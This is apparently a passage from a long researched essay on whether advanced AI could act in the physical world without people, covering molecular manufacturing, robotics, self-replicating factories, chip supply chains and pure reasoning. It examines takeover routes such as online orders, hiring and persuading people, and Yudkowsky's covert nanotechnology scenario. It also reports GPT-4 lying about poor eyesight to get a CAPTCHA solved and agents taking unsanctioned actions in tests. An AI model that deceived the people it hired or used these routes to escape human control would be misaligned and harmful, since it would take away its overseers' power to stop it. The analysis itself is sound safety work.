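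A single tip would also produce material very slowly. In his 2003 exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum printed, Drexler predicted that positioned reactions could run about a million times a second. At that rate, a tip that added two carbon atoms at a time would need about 800 million years to make one gram. A useful factory would need enormous numbers of tips, and the obvious way to get them is for the machines to build more machines.

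### What cells prove

Cells already build with single molecules. A ribosome reads a genetic instruction and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. The bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, which will assemble themselves in a test tube, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Merkle, two longtime advocates of molecular manufacturing, points out that early critics thought thermal noise or quantum effects would make all molecular machines impossible. Ribosomes show that those critics were wrong, just as human brains show that matter can do AI research.

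Bacteria also show how fast molecular machinery can copy itself. Suppose a bacterium weighs 10⁻¹² grams and its colony doubles every 20 minutes. A kilogram is 10¹⁵ times as heavy, and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, so the colony would reach a kilogram after 50 doublings, or about 17 hours, and would outweigh the Earth after about 44 hours.

A lack of food and a build-up of heat stop this long before then. By a rough estimate, a kilogram of bacteria growing at full speed would use about 3 grams of oxygen a minute, the amount normally dissolved in 400 litres of water, and would give off several hundred watts of heat. In *For FAI*, an online discussion from 2013, one contributor quotes a physics professor as saying "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Another notes that rock is already in a low-energy state, so a machine that consumed it would need power from outside. An artificial system that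 ran on electricity would escape some of these limits, but someone would have to supply the electricity and the purified ingredients.

The ribosome proves less about which materials molecular machines could make. It joins about twenty kinds of amino acid into chains that fold up in water, and no cell makes steel or a silicon crystal. The ribosome also makes mistakes. A biologist in the same discussion estimates that about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have an amino acid out of place. Cells survive this because they tolerate errors and replace damaged parts.

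Drexler answered in 1981 that evolution finds only what it can reach in small steps. Organisms also lack graphite composites and metal wires, and engineers make both. This is a good reply to the argument that a machine must be impossible because nature lacks it, but the dry, rigid machines still have no existing example of their own to prove they are possible.

### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

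Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, became the best-known critic. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots will arrive. He gave two reasons, which appear in excerpts that Finney (2001) posted on a mailing list.

Smalley called one of these reasons the "fat fingers" problem. The strength of a bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine would need a separate finger for each of those atoms to fully control a reaction. The fingers are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit into a space one nanometre wide. The other reason was the "sticky fingers" problem. A finger's own atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it often couldn't let go in the right place.

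Freitas and Merkle reply that many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one while a single tip moves the other, and researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The claim that every atom needs its own finger is wrong, because the other atoms' bonds to their neighbours hold them in place.

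Their reply about stickiness is weaker. They argue that many reactions could work even if some don't, and that the ribosome already releases the proteins it makes. But whether a tool releases its load depends on which bond in the chain breaks first, and chemists have to determine that for each tool and each surface.

In the 2003 exchange, Smalley changed his main objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes work in water, and a machine that works in water can't make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could do the job of a solvent. He added that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different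 product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions which work reliably would be more than "a very, very short list".

The objection that controlled synthesis needs water is wrong as a general rule, since industry makes silicon crystals and metals without it. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse this claim about water.

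Drexler did not refute the objection that the list of usable reactions is short. A designer can always choose another reaction only if there are plenty to choose from, including enough to make every part of the machine itself. Drexler's calculations suggested that enough existed, but he had very few experiments. Smalley gave no reason why the list had to stay short. Freitas and Merkle correctly note that one working design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, but this doesn't make a working design likely.

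### The official reviews

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering examined the question soon afterwards and held a workshop in 2003. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Their final report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. These judgments concern robots that copy themselves, so they are little evidence about a fixed factory full of positioned tools.

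A committee of the US National Research Council compared two ways of building from molecules. In one, self-assembly, parts drift through a fluid and stick where they fit. The committee found this feasible for materials and simple devices, but noted that it can't correct errors. The more parts a product has, the more likely at least one is wrong, until almost no product works.

The other way was Drexler's, in which machines place the parts. The committee said that making large objects this way would require a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Passages quoted in *molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post, show that the committee accepted the science behind his arguments. But it called the devices "as-yet unrealizable" and said that building them would require tools that did not exist. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions,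 error rates and speeds such systems would achieve. It asked for experiments to test the theoretical models, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

The American verdict is the more useful of the two because it identifies the missing experimental evidence. Drexler based his case on calculations, and only experiments could show how many of the calculated reactions would work.

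### What laboratories can do now

Researchers at IBM moved single xenon atoms across a metal surface in 1990, but the atoms were only weakly attached and stayed put only in extreme cold. Strong bonds are harder to control. By 2004 an Australian group had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed selected hydrogen atoms with a current from a microscope tip, and let phosphorus compounds react at the gaps. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (Zhong, Ihle and colleagues, 2021) reports joining molecules one at a time on a surface. The paper points out that the flat surface aligns the molecules, so this doesn't take the extra manipulator "fingers" that Smalley said would be needed.

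Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but none did. Both men have since co-written papers on the experiments that come closest to one, which were done at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

The company turns the usual microscope upside down. Tool molecules stand upright on a silicon surface, and a flat silicon chip, which is the workpiece, moves above them. The same molecule acts as the microscope's tip and as the source of the atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they add a pair of carbon atoms at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

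1. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They use another pulse to remove the iodine atom that caps the tool, and so expose its carbon pair.
3. They turn the voltage off and bring the chip towards the tool, going 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt and taking an image after each one.
4. At some point, the carbon bonds to the silicon. As the chip pulls away, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.
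5. They move the chip over an unused tool and take a close-up image of the result.

They repeated this to draw an X from nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added one pair on top of another to make a four-atom chain, a structure nobody had reported before. Once in place, the carbon pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of depositing its carbon. They then made a tool with a carbon atom in place of the germanium and shorter legs to hold the molecule on the surface. This new tool removed silicon every time.

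| Task | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Add a carbon pair to prepared, hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
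| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool, at 4 degrees | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool, at 77 degrees | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

The temperatures are in degrees above absolute zero. The company hopes to sell this technology and keeps much of its data private. Both groups identify their products by comparing images with simulations.

These results show that Smalley's sticky fingers problem is real but not fundamental. On bare silicon, the tool failed to deliver its carbon in nearly half the attempts, but changing the surface or the tool largely removed the problem. The reactions also needed no enzymes or water, since they took place in a vacuum. Smalley's objection that only a short list of reactions would be possible has held up better. So far, the company's tools can only remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add carbon pairs and lengthen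 a carbon chain.

The error rates are also far too high to build a machine. All four carbon steps in the table would succeed in the same run about 70 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 93 percent of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without an error less than once in a thousand tries, and even a tiny machine part might need millions of steps. Error correction can help greatly. Drexler noted in 1981 that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ letters because they check and repair their work. Blue and colleagues made a simple repair by removing a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, but this works only if a tool exists that can undo the mistake.

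Atoms also don't always stay where a tool leaves them. The physicist Richard Jones, who accepts that Drexler's machines break no physical law, has long warned that the surfaces of very small crystals may rearrange themselves. Blue and colleagues saw this happen when they removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows and the remaining atoms paired up in a new position. They could recognise the new pattern in simulations, so a designer might learn to allow for it, but every such effect makes the design harder. It is unclear whether an AI could work all this out without trials. For the carbon transfer, simple calculations on model molecules rated the two competing bonds almost equal and ranked them in the wrong order, although a fuller simulation gave the right result.

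Other laboratories have followed Drexler's original route through biology, and its first step has gone well. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. In 2018, researchers in Munich built an arm about 25 nanometres long from DNA and used electric fields to swing it to chosen positions within milliseconds. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* describes a much smaller arm, a single molecule that moves a short chain of amino acids from one site on a platform to another. These devices work in liquid, and none builds parts for a copy of itself.

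The word "assembler" can mislead. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes clusters of soap-like molecules that make long chains but have no arm to put molecules in chosen places.

### Which designs survive

Laboratories have used positioned reactions to make and break strong bonds, in sequences of up to about ten steps. A person or a computer guides each step with a large microscope in a vacuum chamber, and each tool delivers its carbon once before the operators switch to another. Cells carry out programmed construction and copy themselves in water.

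Nobody has demonstrated Drexler's nanofactory, but no known law of physics forbids it, and Smalley's arguments don't rule it out. Its builders would still need many more reliable reactions, a way to reload the tools, error rates thousands of times lower, and molecular machinery to replace the microscope. Nobody knows whether one set of materials can meet all these requirements.

The assembler proposed in 1986, which could build virtually any stable arrangement of atoms, has much weaker support. Some structures may be stable when finished but impossible to build piece by piece. A stone arch, for example, needs scaffolding until it is complete, and at the scale of atoms there may be no room for scaffolding or for the tool. A free-living robot that copies itself from whatever it finds would be harder still, because it would have to carry all its manufacturing equipment and find its own energy.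 Nobody has demonstrated either machine or published a complete design that others could test.

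## How could software act in the physical world, and could it do without people?

A self-improving AI would have to act through ordinary machines and people, at least at first, because nobody has a nanofactory. Software already acts through both, but it still needs people to build, power and repair the computers it runs on.

### Code has no hands

A program can only change what is in a computer's memory. To affect anything else, it needs a screen, a motor or some other device that somebody owns. A sceptic can build a strong case on this fact:

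1. Greater intelligence doesn't give a program hands. However well it reasons, it can't think a spare part into existence.
2. The program runs on chips that eventually fail. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and those factories depend on power stations, mines, chemical plants and many thousands of skilled people.
3. People control all of these, so they can refuse to supply chips or electricity.
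4. An AI can therefore never do more in the physical world than people allow.

A comparison with biology supports the sceptic. A bacterium can make another bacterium from sugar and a few salts, whereas an AI model can copy its own file in minutes but can't make another computer to run the copy. Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) argues that people will keep bargaining power over AI systems until those systems can maintain their own hardware, and that humanity might deliberately delay that point.

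Steps 1 to 3 are broadly true today, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. To cut off an AI, people would have to notice a reason to do it, agree with one another, and give up whatever the AI was earning for them. So far, companies and governments have mostly competed to supply AI with more chips and electricity.

The sceptic also conflates acting through people with being independent of them. The head of a construction company can put up a tower without laying a brick, but still needs workers. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require independence from people. Even in a closed loop, where AI designs and trains its successor, people could still run the power station and deliver the chips.

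### Connected machines and online orders

Software has controlled lifts, chemical plants and power grids for decades. In 2018 Google announced that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling equipment in several of its data centres, while human operators supervised. Software can also destroy equipment, as the computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, did when it damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. But a program can only make a machine do what the machine is equipped to do, so software that controls a data centre's cooling equipment can't use it to build another data centre.

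Factories that take orders online offer a much wider choice. A customer can upload the design of a circuit board, a metal part or a strand of DNA, pay by card and receive the finished object by post. To place such an order, an AI needs to design the object and use a web browser, and current systems can do both fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model fills in online forms, and shows a circuit board and a car transmission among the model's work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

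People still have several chances to stop an order. The supplier can refuse it, the bank can block the payment, and somebody has to unpack the parts and put them together. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories and finds someone to mix the proteins they send back. The proteins then assemble into a primitive nanotechnology. The scenario assumes that the AI gets the design right with very little testing, and nobody has built the kind of molecular machinery it describes.

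AI agents do not always stay within their instructions online. In 2026, some took unintended actions on real websites, and Semafor reports that agents directed unsanctioned activity at real people during safety tests.

### Paying and persuading people

An AI with money can hire people to do physical work. A freelancer who takes instructions and payment online may never learn whether they came from a person or a program. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had to operate the browser for GPT-4, but newer models can do that themselves. An AI doesn't need to deceive anyone if a company's managers want it to direct their staff.

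Persuasion matters where money isn't enough to get people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

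The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

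The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that people respond to volume and are poor at spotting errors, not that the AI understands the human mind unusually well.

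AI could also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to work by text, and they usually talk to people face to face.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the political experiments again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

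An AI that can raise an extra 20 pence from a volunteer can't necessarily persuade an engineer to hand over a chip factory. The people in the study had agreed to take part and had little to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuasive skill doesn't give an AI access to the people it wants to persuade. Large physical projects need thousands of people to cooperate for years, and wages secure that more dependably than argument. Still, the evidence shows that AI can influence people in short text conversations at least as well as skilled humans can, which is enough to refute the idea that code has no physical effects.

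### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots would let an AI do physical work without hiring anyone. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that poor control has limited robots more than poor hardware. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but people had to program every motion in advance. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it.

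General-purpose AI models have recently begun to provide that control. Williams (2026) traces the change in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to divide a job into steps, such as fetching a rag before cleaning up a spill, but other software had to move the robot. In 2023, Google trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn an instruction and a camera image into movements. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose the exact positions of a robot's gripper itself. It briefly led a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

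OpenAI has since moved its robotics researchers to other teams, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites Shao's report of a simulated test by Nvidia, in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for specialised robot models.

Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could also tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 attempts.

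Humanoid robots show the same unevenness. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and light industrial tasks. It succeeded every time at fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But all the models tested got a combined total of only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single item in the washing machine. Companies that train their own robot models have also had mixed results. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, by Figure's own count, its robots completed household tasks in 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

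Speed is a serious problem for the large models. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot as it walked for 30 seconds. The model had to answer 250 times and took about 40 seconds each time, so the walk required nearly three hours of computation. The simulator paused while the model computed each answer, but a real robot would fall over during the wait.

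Extra time and attempts also account for some of the best simulated results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one set of tasks, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9 percent. On eight kinds of real robot, the model did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It could no longer rely on repeated attempts, because real equipment has safety and mechanical limits. A partial solution is to let the slow model decide what to do while a small, fast controller handles balance and movement, which worked on a humanoid in the same study.

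Few humanoid robots do industrial work yet. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 (Ведомости, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Counterpoint Research found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots (杨, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, 2026). Factories already use more than four million conventional industrial robots, which repeat fixed motions very reliably but depend on people to set them up and repair them.

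The robots' success rate with the washing machine doubled in two months, and it may soon be much higher. But a factory that runs without people needs robots that almost never fail, and that can repair one another when they do.

### Von Neumann's automaton

An AI that was independent of people would need machines that could replace every machine it relied on, themselves included. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether any machine could build a copy of itself. There seemed to be a logical obstacle. The machine would need a complete plan of itself, but the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on forever. His solution has four steps:

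1. A constructor reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever machine the tape describes from a stock of parts.
2. A copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the tape, and puts the duplicate into the new machine.
4. If the tape describes a constructor, a copier and a controller, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape.

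The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it mechanically. Living cells use the same method, reading their DNA to make proteins and separately copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. His machine can also improve. If someone changes the tape to describe a better constructor, the next machine will have that constructor and pass it on.

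This removes the logical objection to self-reproducing machines but doesn't address the practical difficulty. Von Neumann's machine has a plentiful supply of ready-made parts, so it doesn't have to mine ore or manufacture motors.

### The lunar factory and closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon, starting from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make and assemble parts, all on solar power. The team hoped that the factory, which nobody has built, could make its own mass in new equipment in about a year.

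The team's central concept was closure, the share of a self-reproducing production system's parts, materials and energy that the system can supply itself. They thought such a system could reach 90 to 96 percent closure by mass, and that Earth would send the rest, mainly electronics and other hard-to-make parts.

Even high closure leaves a system dependent on its suppliers. At 95 percent, each new 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes from Earth. If the number of factories doubles every year for ten years, 1 factory becomes 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones need more than 5,000 tonnes of imports. Copying stops whenever those imports do. Mass is also a misleading measure, since a factory that makes everything except a few kilograms of chips has a closure of over 99.9 percent but still can't finish a copy without them.

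The world economy already has complete closure, meaning that it makes everything it uses, including chip factories, from natural materials and energy. It needs people to do this, but people are physical systems too, so a fully automated economy is physically possible if machines can do every job people do. This leaves the engineering question of which jobs machines would take over last.

### How fast could an automated industry grow?

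If robots could do all the work of making more robots, industry could grow exponentially without any new ideas. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, call this an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally industry moves to molecular manufacturing.

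They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. This is conceivable because fruit flies can double their combined mass in a few days. Such growth couldn't last long, however. Davidson and colleagues estimated that solar power could multiply the Earth's energy supply by about 3,000, a limit that weekly doubling would reach in 12 weeks. Weekly doubling would also need machinery that reproduces as fast as insects do, which nobody knows how to build.

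Binder's estimate of yearly doubling has a firmer basis, because it uses methods of production that already exist. The calculation has three steps:

1. US government tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one holds.
2. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the industries then have to produce as well.
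3. A method that von Neumann devised for economics gives the fastest rate at which all these industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make.

The resulting doubling time for physical output is about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories would have no workers. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Even with full reinvestment, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than to one if the economy gave up fossil fuels. In an interview with Forethought, he defended a figure of roughly a year even under heavy regulation.

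Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot running day and night in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI, and assumes the robot works as well as the person. But even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because they make up a small part of total output.

The explosion would also start slowly, because the economy now has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make many more. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

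The obvious objection to his calculation is that it begins when AI can do all the work that people do. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but a success rate of 41 percent means they are still not close.

A second difficulty is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This assumes that anyone could do any job. A redundant lorry driver can't quickly learn to polish the mirrors of a chip-making machine, so production could run short of particular skills much sooner.

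The tables also leave out bottlenecks, because they record only what the average firm in each industry buys. They don't show that one essential machine comes from a single company, or that it takes years to train the people who make it. The factories they describe are run by people, and companies would have to design and test fully robotic ones.

Governments might also forbid such growth. Binder expects regulation to delay it but thinks competition between countries would prevent a lasting ban, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than the rest. He may underestimate how willing countries are to forgo a profitable technology. Most of Europe has grown hardly any genetically modified crops for decades, although farmers elsewhere profit from them. But a country would find it much harder to accept a rival's weapons output doubling every year than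 to accept losing some farm income.

### One scarce input

Suppose the number of robots doubles every year. After ten years there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. Now suppose that each robot needs a fixed amount of some input that nothing can replace, and that the supply of this input grows by only 3 percent a year. Over ten years, the supply rises by 34 percent. Once the robots use all of it, their number can grow only as fast as the supply, by 3 percent a year.

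How soon this happens depends on how much of the input goes to robots at first, assuming they can take the rest from other users.

| Share of the input that robots use at first | Years of doubling before the limit | Number of robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.3 times as many |
| 10% | 3.5 | 13 times as many |
| 1% | 6.9 | 134 times as many |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 1,024 times as many |

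As this example shows, the sceptics are right that one slow-growing input eventually limits how fast everything else can grow. But the world may change enormously before that happens, and engineers can delay it. Each time they halve the amount of the input that a robot needs, they gain about another year of doubling, and if they find a substitute, the limit disappears. Anyone forecasting yearly doubling therefore has to identify the scarcest inputs and estimate how fast their supply can grow.

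### What a chip factory needs

Advanced chips are a good candidate for the scarce input, because both the robots and the AI that controls them need chips. Companies make one roughly as follows:

1. Refiners turn quartz into extremely pure silicon. Other firms grow it into large crystals and cut these into thin discs, or wafers.
2. Engineers design the circuit, and a specialist makes the patterned plates, or masks, for printing it.
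3. A chip factory, or fab, prints and etches the circuit layer by layer. This takes many hundreds of steps and about three months, and uses very pure water, special gases and a steady supply of electricity.
4. Another plant tests the chips and joins them to memory chips, of the kind that only a few companies make.

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and depends on thousands of suppliers. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. An AI that took over a chip factory would soon need replacement parts from many other companies, each with its own suppliers. To do without people entirely, it would have to automate all of them.

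A new chip fab costs around $20 billion. Builders in Taiwan often finish the building in about two years, but construction usually takes longer elsewhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production at the end of 2024. Construction took only part of this time, because a company also has to order and install the machines, train staff, and adjust the process until most chips work.

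Robots that worked day and night could put up the building faster, and a more capable AI might find the right settings sooner. Neither would remove the delay entirely, because ASML's suppliers would also need new factories and each wafer would still have to go through hundreds of steps. One generation of the chip production loop therefore takes several years at present.

The shortage need not hold back every kind of robot. Many motors and sensors run on simpler chips from older fabs, and one large model in a data centre can direct many robots that each carry only a small controller. But the data centre still needs the most advanced chips, and running a growing number of AI researchers would need them too.

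### How long people could withhold what AI needs

Chips still need human maintenance after they leave the factory. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, most of them caused by hardware faults. Software can restart the work on other chips, but someone has to replace broken parts. A data centre without staff would gradually lose capacity. If its electricity supply failed, it would stop as soon as its back-up power ran out.

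Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself without people, including self-repair, a lasting energy supply and the manufacture of new hardware. He suggests that with current technology, full self-sufficiency could take more than a century. The estimate is weak evidence because he asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology. Binder's figures imply a much shorter wait, but they assume robots that can already do all the work. Nobody has a good estimate of how long it will take to develop such robots.

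Until machines can do without people, people could in principle stop an AI by withholding chips and electricity. Doing so may become harder long before machines reach that point. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers come to depend on the same data centres as the AI, switching it off would also stop those services. An AI could then have a great deal of influence over people while still relying on them for spare parts.

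## Can thinking replace physical experiments?

Thinking can replace some experiments, especially in fields where people have already made many measurements. Nobody has shown that it could replace all of them for a new kind of machine. This matters because even an AI with money, robots and willing helpers has to know what to build. If it could work out a design by reasoning alone, its first attempt might succeed within weeks, but if it had to test hundreds of prototypes, it would need laboratories and years, and people would have time to notice.

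### Yudkowsky's falling apple

The best-known case for pure reasoning is a short story by Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After about seven weeks the flickering stops, and the 4.2 million bits form a picture. Another picture follows every ten years. By the third, physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the senders' universe, though they have never done an experiment there.

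Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame.

On average, a yes-or-no observation rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 observations could at best single out one theory among about a million equally likely ones. A webcam picture can contain millions of bits. A finite amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but that limit is far above what people achieve.

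The story ends with a version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, in which the humans design molecular machines by simulation and get unwitting laboratories in the other universe to make the first ones. The senders notice nothing, and the whole process takes three days of their time. Yudkowsky intends the humans to represent an AI and the senders to represent humanity. But his humans have more help than the moral suggests. They first read some of the senders' physics papers and learn the results of others' experiments, and the three days last half a billion years for them.

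In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Most of the bits in a video are redundant, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The video also fits many theories. The apple's fall would look the same if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and acceleration, so an ideal reasoner might well think of general relativity, but it would have no good reason to prefer that theory to the others.

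More video of the same kind wouldn't help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre, and a slight draught would move them much further. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure to measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s. titotal concludes that a reasoner needs observations that suit the question, and often special equipment to make them.

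Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the theory, which is plausible. But building a machine requires knowing which theory is true. A real AI would also start with far more than a webcam, since it could read the whole scientific literature, including a century of tests of relativity. The practical question is therefore whether existing records contain the facts a particular project needs.

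### Could a new machine work the first time?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum essay, argues that thinking can't replace physical experiments in developing molecular machines. It accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every component on it. No such catalogue of tested parts exists for molecular machines, and experiments on other things wouldn't make up for the lack of one.

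Yudkowsky replied that in 2008 the same style of argument would have led people to say that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. Some people did tell him that, and an AI system far short of superintelligence has since done it. The author answered that proteins are an easier case because they all consist of the same few building blocks.

Another commenter suggested that people depend on experiments partly because they reason so badly. A mind that almost never made a mistake could follow much longer chains of inference and combine many weak clues. It could also leave wide safety margins, as engineers did when they built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses. The commenter would not bet at even odds either for or against a superintelligence being able to build nanobots without running any experiments first.

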